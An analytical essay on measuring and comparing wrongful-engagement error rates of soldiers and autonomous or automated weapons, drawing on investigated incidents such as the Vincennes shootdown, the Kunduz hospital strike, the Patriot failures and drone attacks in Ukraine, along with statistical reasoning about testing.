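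Friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, which led Congress to commission the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993). Armies had generally put the figure below 2 per cent. Two US Army colonels disputed this: Steinweg, in *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide*, questioned it on the basis of small medical studies from past wars, and Sa'adah, in *Friendly Fire*, called it nonsense and argued that casualty surveys showed rates five or possibly ten times as high. Better counting may explain part of the increase in 1991. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* points out that assessment teams reached the destroyed tanks, which made the count far more accurate than in earlier wars.

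The figures of 2 and 24 per cent, however, are shares of an army's own dead, not error rates. They depend on how many soldiers the enemy kills. If Iraqi forces had killed another 1,000 Americans, the share would have fallen from 24 to 3 per cent even if US gunners had made just as many errors.

Later figures are patchy. StrategyPage's *Leadership* lists eight American friendly-fire deaths in Afghanistan in 2001 and 17 in Iraq in 2003. Its figure for 1991 is 15, less than half the Pentagon's, so its other numbers may also be too low. Stars and Stripes (2003) describes an incident in Afghanistan in which US fighter pilots mistook a night training exercise for an attack, and one of them dropped a 500-pound bomb that killed four Canadian soldiers.

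The Center for Army Lessons Learned found that friendly fire was most likely early in a campaign, in poor visibility, and along the boundary between two units. A fair test of how well soldiers or machines identify targets would have to include these conditions in realistic proportions.

### Three shootings

Three well-documented or first-hand cases show how trained people with good equipment can attack the wrong target.

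On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Airbus followed a normal commercial route, and the ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that it was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. But crew members told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them and gaining speed. About seven minutes after take-off he fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

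The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. An operator had probably picked up the signal of a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas and attached it to the airliner, which CNA would call a misassociation. The large displays did not show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive numbers on a small screen during a fight to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty thought stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. Because the crew had expected an attack, this distortion fits the scenario fulfilment Arkin described.

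A program that read the altitude directly would not have made that mistake, but it might still have shot down the airliner, depending on its rule for when to fire. The ship's crew had sent radio warnings and received no answer, so a rule to fire on any aircraft that keeps approaching and ignores warnings would have killed the same 290 people.

Equipment failed more seriously at Kunduz, in Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015, but no single failure was enough to cause the deaths. Drake reconstructs the sequence in *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems*. A US AC-130 gunship took off early, without the list of protected buildings on board. Its data link and video feed failed. A missile forced it off course, and the coordinates of its target, a Taliban compound, then led the crew to an empty field. They searched by eye and found a building that looked similar, which was a hospital run by Médecins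 Sans Frontières.

The crew sent the new coordinates to their superiors, who confirmed them without the required check against their list of protected sites. Ground troops, who had been fighting for nearly five days, confirmed the target without seeing it. Both groups assumed that the gunship's crew had identified the target correctly, so their confirmations added almost nothing to the crew's guess. The attack began at 2:08 in the morning and lasted 29 minutes. Twelve minutes into it, staff at Bagram air base learned that the target was a hospital, but they took another 17 minutes to realize that the attack was a mistake, and by then the gunship had left.

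The strike killed 42 people, by the hospital's count, and wounded 37 others. A US investigation acknowledged 30 deaths, according to Small Wars Journal. Some people alleged that the attack was deliberate, but military investigators concluded that it was unintentional. Sixteen service members received administrative punishments. The broken data link partly explains the strike, but the crew could still have held fire over a building it had not identified.

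In the third case, nothing seems to have broken. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. They were twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, and his men hit fellow Rangers. One had a gunshot wound, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

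Agreement between several reports is strong evidence only if the observers could have disagreed. If the snipers and gunners already knew about the intercepts, they were presumably looking for enemy fighters, and any movement would have looked like confirmation. Ramos does not say how much they knew, and his is one man's account, written from memory 17 years later. He concludes that people should keep the decision to fire in close ground combat, but accepts that software that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The incident supports his point about software better than his point about people, since a person made the decision with every input he could have asked for.

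### What soldiers admitted in Iraq

The best-known evidence on deliberate misconduct, as opposed to mistakes, is a survey by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team IV, which Arkin relied on. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006. It mainly studied their mental health, but at commanders' request it also covered battlefield ethics for the first time. According to the Army's release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), about 10 per cent admitted mistreating non-combatants, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary.

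Another team asked the same questions in 2007. Army doctors then used them to test an ethics course, in which officers discussed scenes from war films with their troops. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) compared random samples from one brigade before and after the course. The table gives percentages of soldiers and excludes the Marines.

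| Answer | All units, 2006 | All units, 2007 | One brigade, before the course | Same brigade, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 37 | 34 | 30 | 21 |
| Damaged private property unnecessarily | 13 | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36 | 34 | 36 | 59 |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44 | 41 | 42 | 64 |

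The published figures for 2006 are not all consistent. The 13 per cent for property damage alone is higher than the Army's 10 per cent for all mistreatment, though the Army's figure includes Marines. According to Human Rights First, a campaign group, 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of Marines would report an injury or killing. The question had a five-point scale, and these percentages count only those who agreed or strongly agreed. The rest include people who chose the middle option, so they cannot all be counted as willing to cover up a killing.

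More importantly, nobody asked these soldiers whether they had killed a civilian, so the survey cannot supply a rate of unlawful killing. It can show that abuse was fairly common and that many troops would hesitate to report it. Anonymity probably helped, but soldiers may still have hidden what they had done. Mental Health Advisory Team V, which ran the 2007 survey, called its ethics questions "un-validated scales", meaning that nobody had established how well the answers match behaviour. According to HuffPost, officials also said that the 2006 team had picked the units with the most combat, so the results may overstate misconduct in the force as a whole.

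The survey is now twenty years old and covers one country's troops in one counterinsurgency. The Navy ran a similar study of its sailors but left out the ethics questions. According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the Army's acting surgeon general told reporters when the survey's results appeared that troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them. That is hard to reconcile with the survey itself, in which one in ten admitted that they had.

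The course seems to have helped. Unnecessary damage to property fell by almost two thirds, and willingness to report a killing rose by about half. The drop in hitting and kicking was small enough to be due to chance. Warner's team had no control group, but they argue that misconduct would probably have increased without the course, since soldiers who had been in Iraq longer tended to report more of it. If so, a 60-to-90-minute discussion changed the human baseline considerably.

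### Separating error from crime

How much a robot without anger would help depends on how many of the deaths are errors and how many are crimes. Fatigue, fear and expectation mostly lead to errors, such as when a soldier mistakes a farmer for someone planting a bomb. Revenge leads to crimes. So do unlawful orders, which soldiers can carry out without anger, although some refuse.

In the 2006 survey, troops with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating non-combatants. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008) replied that nobody had shown that mental illness caused the misconduct, and suggested that guilt over what soldiers had done might instead cause the distress. Warner and colleagues found that the amount of combat a soldier had seen was the strongest predictor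 of mistreatment, and they found no effect of post-traumatic stress after allowing for combat exposure. Only 28 soldiers in that analysis admitted mistreatment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Heavy combat also exhausts and frightens soldiers and gives them little time to check who they are shooting at. The units that commit the most abuse may therefore make the most honest mistakes too, and researchers cannot tell the two apart by counting bodies.

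First reports can mislead too. In April 2006, US Marines in Hamdania, Iraq, took a disabled 54-year-old man named Hashim Awad from his home and shot him by the road. They then planted a rifle and a shovel beside him so that he would look like an insurgent digging in a bomb, according to the ACLU's *Naval Criminal Investigative Demand (NCIS) Documents*. If people had believed this story, the killing would have counted as a lawful engagement. Even if someone had later proved that Awad was a civilian, it might have passed for the same honest mistake that other soldiers made about farmers.

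## Measuring how often programmed weapons fail, and why

Armies do not appear to publish error rates for either autonomous weapons or soldiers. Outsiders have only a few investigated accidents and test results to work from. They can learn from the accidents how weapons fail, but they cannot calculate a failure rate because successful engagements mostly leave no public record.

Machines are easier to study than soldiers in one respect. An investigator can rerun a program with the same inputs, but can't return a frightened soldier to the same situation. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce the best-known software failure in a weapon, which occurred at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia.

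### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the air base there never fired at it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, examined the machine instructions in the Patriot's software. Its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traced the failure to how the computer handled time.

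When a Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be a moment later. It then processes only the radar returns from a limited region, called the range gate, around that point. The computer confirms the object as a Scud if it appears inside the gate, but loses the missile if the gate is in the wrong place.

The prediction needs the missile's speed and the time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so that after an hour it stood at 36,000. To get seconds, the program had to multiply the count by 0.1. A computer stores numbers in binary, and one tenth in binary never ends, just as one third never ends in decimal:

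`0.1 = 0.0001100110011001100110011001100...`

The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the number off. Cutting it after 23 binary places reproduces the errors that GAO published. The stored value is then 838,860 / 8,388,608 (the lower number is 2 to the power of 23), which is slightly less than a tenth:

`0.1 − 838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds lost per tick`

The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3,600,000 ticks:

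`3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds`

A missile moving at 2,000 metres per second travels about 687 metres in that time, the same distance given in GAO's table. GAO's text gives the Scud a lower speed of 3,750 mph, which would make the shift about 575 metres, still enough to put the gate in the wrong place.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
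|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50%, the point at which tracking fails |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 why the timing error affected the prediction. Programmers had improved the time conversion in some parts of the program but not in others, so the computer was comparing an accurate time with an inaccurate one. The prediction depends on the interval between the two times, so if both had been wrong by nearly the same amount, the errors should have almost cancelled.

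Engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot at Soviet aircraft in Europe, move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia it did not move and ran for days. The Israelis had attached data recorders to their Patriots and found that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The US project office received this finding on 11 February. US commanders had decided against recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down.

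The project office released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Nobody had used the Israeli data to calculate the limit, about 20 hours, although this takes only one line of arithmetic. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The Seattle Times reported in *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) that, according to Army documents, the new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, the day before the attack. GAO says it reached Dhahran on 26 February.

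*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, attributes the Patriot failure to the distance between the contractors who wrote the program and the soldiers who used it. The specialists knew about the error and had a fix, but did not hurry because they assumed that nobody would leave the computer on for so long. This explanation seems right. The study also objects to the usual definition of software failure as code not meeting its requirements. If nobody wrote "must run for 100 hours" into the requirements, the Patriot's code arguably met them.

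### Two allied aircraft in 2003

The Dhahran battery failed to shoot at an enemy missile because of a clock error. Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The causes this time were an overly broad classification rule, a false radar track, and crews who had learned to trust the system.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because of the aircraft's flight profile and its failure to answer an electronic identification signal. The people who set the classification criteria had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available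 worldwide, rather than on those Iraq was likely to have, which made the criteria so broad that a jet descending to land met them.

The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the signal, probably had a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. The battery could have used a second, simpler identification code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air. They had about a minute to decide, and they had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

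The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, only one of which was the aircraft's transponder. The US military's account, in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributes the misidentification to the transponder and finds no negligence. A working transponder would have saved the two men, but tighter criteria probably would have too, and the people who ran the Patriot were responsible for those criteria.

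In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, describes the other shooting. Commanders wanted a second look before the system fired any more missiles, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But only the standby setting had been keeping the system from firing, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F-18.

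An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army had trained them to do. His explanation is close to what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Hawley had advised caution about the automatic mode as early as 1992. Breaking Defense quotes his later conclusion that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If he is right, an army cannot prove that people controlled a weapon just by showing that someone sat at the console.

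By Hawley's count, two of the Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights, which makes the error rate about one in 20,000 flights. Both figures are correct. They differ because the first is a rate per engagement and the second a rate per flight, and the two error rates for soldiers at a checkpoint differ for the same reason. The board judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles, since it engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. It also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board wrote that with 60 batteries watching so many flights, even very unlikely failures could kill someone.

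After White's death the Army switched its Patriots to manual firing. This change may have ended the incidents, as War on the Rocks says, but Baghdad fell a week later, and the Patriots then had much less to shoot at. A similar misidentification occurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to a combination of problems, some of them systemic.

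### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung out of control during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than a dozen. The gun could aim under computer control. A spokesman for the South African defence force first said that the computerised gun appeared to have jammed and then fired uncontrollably, and news reports around the world described a robot that had killed its crew.

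In early 2008, the official inquiry blamed an undetected mechanical failure in which a small pin had sheared. The engineer Richard Young, whose company had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air defence guns in the 1990s, had earlier told reporters that he could not believe the fault was purely mechanical. He said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials.

The inquiry's account is better supported than Young's, because investigators could examine the broken pin, while Young was recalling trials from a decade earlier. The inquiry's explanation also requires no software error if the gun was already firing when the pin broke. Young's memory of the trials still matters, because it suggests that people had seen similar behaviour and that the accident might have been foreseeable. If the inquiry was right, Lohatla is mainly a warning about maintenance and about where soldiers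 stand when a gun fires, although people often cite it as a warning about autonomous weapons.

### Drones without a radio link

In the accidents above, the weapons' software either followed written rules or played no part. There is much less public evidence on drones that recognise targets with learned classifiers.

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* about a test in which drones had killed Russian soldiers without human direction. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten quadcopters flew to the front in what the company called "Terminator mode", searched an area and attacked what they found, without sending back video. The company later flew piloted drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck",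 according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

The only source for the claim is Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that Ukrainian officials said at a news conference that people always have the final call, and that Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the trial. Even if every detail is true, the test provides almost no evidence about accuracy. Ten drones went out, and the later flight found three targets. Several drones may have hit the same truck, or crashed, or attacked something that the later flight missed. Nobody saw whether the soldiers were fighting, wounded or trying to surrender. The number of wrongful engagements is therefore unknown.

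There is more physical evidence about the attack in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city, on 6 July 2026. A Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. *The New York Times* investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out why Ukrainian investigators think that no operator was steering:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
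- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside, small computers for robotics that cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the type from photographs and denied selling them in Russia.
- Nobody had encrypted the module. It held images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack.

Some of the drones failed to explode, which is why so much survived. But the reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and the article does not show the remains of the one that killed the three people. The claim that this drone was autonomous is therefore partly an inference from the others. The inference seems fairly strong, because nobody picked up a signal from any of the group.

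According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was to pick out propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it reached the tanks. The deaths therefore don't appear to result from mistaken identity, and the classifier may have worked perfectly. The people who chose a petrol station in a city as the destination put civilians at risk whether or not the drone hit the tanks, and that choice also matters for who is liable.

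Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously* that when jamming cuts a drone's communications link, no one can verify what the drone saw, even after the strike. The Zaporizhzhia modules show that this is a little too strong, because recovered software can reveal what a drone was looking for. The software does not reveal what the camera saw in the last few seconds unless the developers made the drone store a record, and the published accounts mention none.

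Nobody can calculate an error rate from this attack either. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, but there is no public count of how many flew or what they hit.

### How many clean trials are enough?

If a developer tests a weapon and reports that it made no mistakes, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of tests. A weapon that attacks the wrong target once in every 100 engagements, on average, has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 tests without an error.

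Let p be the true error rate and n the number of independent trials. The chance of a clean run is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent:

`(1 − p)^n = 0.05`

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So

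`p ≈ 3/n`

After 100 trials without an error, the 95 per cent upper bound on a weapon's error rate is still about 3 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 trials without an error, or about 4,700 in total if one error occurs.

The Patriot's success against nine missiles out of nine in 2003 therefore seems less conclusive. The shortcut is too rough for so few trials, but the full equation gives an upper bound of 28 per cent on the failure rate. A system that failed against one missile in four could plausibly have stopped all nine.

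The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. If a drone flies past the same ten trucks 300 times on one sunny afternoon, the 3,000 results are far from independent. A trial also counts only if the weapon could have made the mistake being measured, so a test of whether it spares civilian trucks must include civilian trucks. The Patriot's clock error grew the longer the system ran, so 3,000 tests of four hours each could have failed to reveal it.

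Each new version of a weapon's software strictly needs its own trials, because a change that fixes one error may introduce another. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the 1990–91 Gulf conflict. Developers can run millions of trials in simulation, which helps a great deal with errors in the code, but a simulation contains its makers' assumptions. If they assume that the road to a checkpoint is flat, the simulation will never test the gun against a car that speeds up on a slope.

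### Twenty fighters in a crowd

When lawful targets are rare, a classifier with a low error rate can still flag mostly wrong targets. Suppose it is applied to 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters and the rest are civilians. If it correctly flags 95 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians, a manufacturer could describe it as 95 per cent accurate, but 49 of the 68 people it flags would be civilians.

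It flags 19 of the 20 fighters. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 980 people, which is 49 civilians. Of the 68 people it flags, 72 per cent are civilians. The same classifier gives very different results in other crowds:

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 72% |
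| 2 | about 2 | about 50 | 96% |

To lower the civilian share to 5 per cent in the crowd with 20 fighters, the developer would have to cut false flags from 5 per cent of civilians to about 0.1 per cent. By the rule above, showing this would take a test with about 3,000 civilians and no false flags. A commander can also lower the civilian share by sending the weapon only where nearly everyone is a fighter.

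Targets were even rarer over Iraq in 2003 than in this crowd, with nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights. If the Patriot had mistaken only one flight in 1,000 for a missile and fired each time, it would have attacked 41 friendly aircraft.

To judge a claim that a system is accurate, a reader needs to know both how often it catches real targets and how often it flags things that are not targets. Published figures often cover only one of these. In 2024 Bloomberg reported a comparison from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which uses Maven, a system that finds possible targets in images. People correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time. Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Recognition software has improved since then, and newer versions may do much better. But the comparison does not include how often either the people or the software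 mistook something else for a tank, so a commander cannot use it to judge which would more often attack, for example, a tractor by mistake.

### Why weapons do worse in the field than in tests

The drop in snow is an example of distribution shift, in which the inputs a system receives in use differ from those in its training and testing. The difference can be small. In 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental program that looked for missiles in images. It had been trained on pictures of a single missile viewed at an angle. When it received pictures of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence suggested 90 per cent.

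Written rules can also work less well when the surroundings change. The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit by mistake. Hawley explains that the Patriot works much lower, among aircraft. *Machine Failing* adds that missile defences need very different software settings in field tests and in real use, so a test may not cover the settings soldiers will use in combat.

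Tests also seldom include an opponent who is trying to make the weapon fail. The book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes an exception, in which US Marines tried to approach a robot that had learned to detect people by watching Marines walk around for days. All eight reached it undetected. Some turned somersaults, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. These tricks only made the robot miss people, but an enemy could also make a civilian vehicle look like a military one. An error rate measured without an opponent is a poor guide to how often the weapon will fail once an enemy has studied it, perhaps using a captured, unencrypted module.

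Jamming and interference can corrupt what a weapon detects, as with the false missile track that led to White's death. They can also cut off the operator who might correct the weapon. Scharre is more concerned with this second effect. He measures risk partly by how much damage a failing weapon can do before someone can intervene. A gun with an alert crew may fire for only a few seconds before they stop it, while a drone that has lost its link can damage anything it can still reach.

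The loss of the radio link also distorts the statistics. An army can easily collect video and logs from flights where the radio works, but it recovers little or nothing from jammed flights, where the software operates without human control and errors are probably more common. An error rate based on these recordings would therefore be too low, even if nobody had hidden anything.

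## Comparing soldier and machine fairly

Suppose an army wants to know whether a gun on a mast would kill fewer of the wrong people at its checkpoints than soldiers do. It could take the gun's error rate from the manufacturer's tests and the soldiers' error rate from casualty files, but these figures would not be comparable. The tests probably took place in good weather with nobody trying to fool the gun, and the casualty files leave out the cars that soldiers let through. A fair comparison would follow five rules:

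1. Both do the same task. If the soldiers have to warn drivers and fire only as a last resort, a test of whether the gun can tell a car from a lorry is not enough.
2. Both work in the same surroundings, including dusk, rain, dust and an enemy who has studied them.
3. Both get the same information. If the gun has a radar that measures speed, the soldiers should see the radar's reading too. Otherwise the test may show only that radar is useful.
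4. The same definition of error applies to both. Every wrongful engagement counts, whatever its cause, and so does every attacker who gets through.
5. The result gives the total harm over a stated period, as well as the harm per attack.

Even a simple weapon's reliability depends on its surroundings and its user. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a rifle that rarely jams in a temperate forest but may jam often in a sandy desert, where a marine who keeps sand out of it will get better results than a novice. The article concludes that no weapon has a single reliability score, and it recommends comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones.

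The same article explains why the definition of error matters. If a crew fires an anti-radiation missile where civilian transmitters are operating, the missile may well hit one of them while working as designed. A comparison that counted only malfunctions would leave out anyone killed by the strike.

In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if it can show that the weapon complies with the law of war at least as well as soldiers would there. He thinks this may happen soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities. Ramos, the former Ranger who gave the order to fire on his own side, similarly distinguishes open sea and structured airspace from close combat on the ground. These categories are too broad for a test.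 The air category, for example, would include the Patriots that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, which were operating among thousands of friendly flights.

### Fewer errors per attack, more deaths

Harm per attack and total harm can move in opposite directions. In a simple form,

`wrongful deaths = attacks × share of attacks that are wrongful × deaths per wrongful attack`

Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks in a month and ten are wrongful. A machine then halves the error rate to 5 per cent, but it finds targets so quickly that the army carries out 300 attacks. Fifteen of them are wrongful. If each wrongful attack kills one person, deaths rise from ten to 15, which is an increase of half:

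`3 × 0.5 = 1.5`

The manufacturer could truthfully say that its machine makes half as many errors per attack. But wrongful deaths would stay level only if the error rate fell by the same factor as the number of attacks rose, which here means by two thirds.

The number of attacks can rise by far more than this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives an example in which people find 100 lawful targets a year and a system generates 50 a day, which is 18,250 a year, or about 180 times as many. If the army attacked them all, and people had been wrong in 10 per cent of their attacks, the system's error rate would have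 to be below about 0.055 per cent to avoid adding wrongful attacks. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 5,500 independent trials without an error.

Shereshevsky is more worried about lawful attacks. The law of war permits fighters to attack lawful targets but does not require them to, and armies have often held back because they could not find or hit everything. Software removes that limit. Each extra attack can lawfully kill bystanders, so total harm could rise even if the software never misidentified anyone. He suggests that when software helps choose the target, the law could presume a strike unlawful above a fixed level of civilian harm, or could restrict such strikes to high-value targets.

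More attacks are not always worse for civilians, however. Faster targeting might end a battle sooner, or replace a week of shelling with a few precise strikes. Shereshevsky accepts that nobody knows whether armies without this software would destroy much less in a bitter urban war. The fairest measure of total harm is therefore probably the number of civilians killed to achieve the same military result, such as taking the same town, although no two battles are quite alike.

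### One hundred failures at once

An average also doesn't show whether errors occur separately or together. Suppose 100 soldiers each have a 1 per cent chance of shooting the wrong person on a given day, and their errors are independent. On average, one of them will do so. Now suppose 100 robots share a software defect, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the day's conditions trigger it and cause every robot to shoot the wrong person. The average is again one, because a 1 per cent chance of 100 errors averages to one.

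| On one day | 100 independent soldiers | 100 robots with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrongful shootings | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more | Less than one in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance of 100 | Practically zero | 1% |

For a few months the robots would probably look far better than the soldiers. They have a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 days without an error, while the soldiers would have shot about 100 people by then. An army that judged by experience could easily conclude that the robots were safe and buy more of them, which would make the eventual failure larger.

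Testing can mislead in the same way. If the army tests all 100 robots together on one afternoon, it has run only one independent trial for a fault they all share, although it might report 100.

The example is unfair to machines in one respect, because real soldiers don't make mistakes independently either. They share orders, training and intelligence, and at Kunduz several groups relied on one crew's mistake. But a hundred soldiers rarely react identically, and one of them may notice that something is wrong. Machines have an advantage once engineers find the fault, because a single correction can repair every copy. The correction may still come too late, as it did for the Patriot's clock error.

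Commanders can reduce the worst case without changing the average. They can switch on ten robots before the other 90, run different software on some of them, or make each one stop after a single shot until a person has checked the result. If all the robots fired at the same moment, stopping after one shot would not save the first 100 victims, so this measure works best with a staggered start.

### Why "human or machine" is often the wrong choice

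Most attacks that involve AI come from analysts, lawyers and commanders working with decision-support software. A commander could not work out how often this group attacks the wrong person from the software's error rate alone.

Heller (2023) made one of the most detailed cases for comparing soldiers with machines, basing it on experiments rather than on soldiers' crimes. In simulated combat with little sleep and harsh weather, experienced Rangers and Navy SEALs lost more attention, memory and reasoning than people do when drunk or sedated. In other studies, anxiety reduced the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40 per cent and almost doubled the share of wrong decisions police officers made about whether to shoot, to nearly one in five. Training does not seem to reduce the underlying biases much. In six realistic scenarios, experienced naval air-defence officers showed the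 same biases as trainees.

Heller infers that giving a person control over an autonomous weapon in combat brings these weaknesses back. He would have people make the important decisions beforehand, when they are calm and have time, by certifying that the weapon can carry out the mission. The argument has some force, but calm people also make mistakes about places they have never seen. In the invented checkpoint example, someone with plenty of time to think wrongly assumed that the road to the checkpoint was flat. Heller also seems too pessimistic about soldiers. He writes that armies do not choose the setting in which their soldiers have to decide, yet the new checkpoint procedures in Iraq in 2005 changed that setting and greatly reduced casualties.

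Marta Bo, a researcher in international law, replied in 2025 that the contest between humans and machines is largely artificial. People choose the training data, label it and decide what counts as a target. The software then influences what analysts and commanders believe. When a strike goes wrong, the cause is usually several linked errors, and it may be impossible to attribute the death to either the people or the software. She also argued that states have not agreed how many errors are acceptable, and that nobody can compare a machine's errors with soldiers' errors without statistics on the soldiers.

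Heller conceded that people and machines working together deserve study, but answered that some states will use autonomous weapons to replace soldiers directly. His standard requires only that the machine do at least as well as soldiers in the same situation, so it does not need an agreed maximum number of errors. On the missing statistics, he pointed to the psychological experiments and to records of how accurately soldiers shoot. His case is weaker here, because the experiments mostly compare stressed people with rested ones, and shooting accuracy measures whether a soldier hits the person aimed at, not whether that person was a lawful target. If the state bears the burden of proof, as he says, and the human baseline is missing, his own rule would seem to forbid most uses of autonomous weapons for now.

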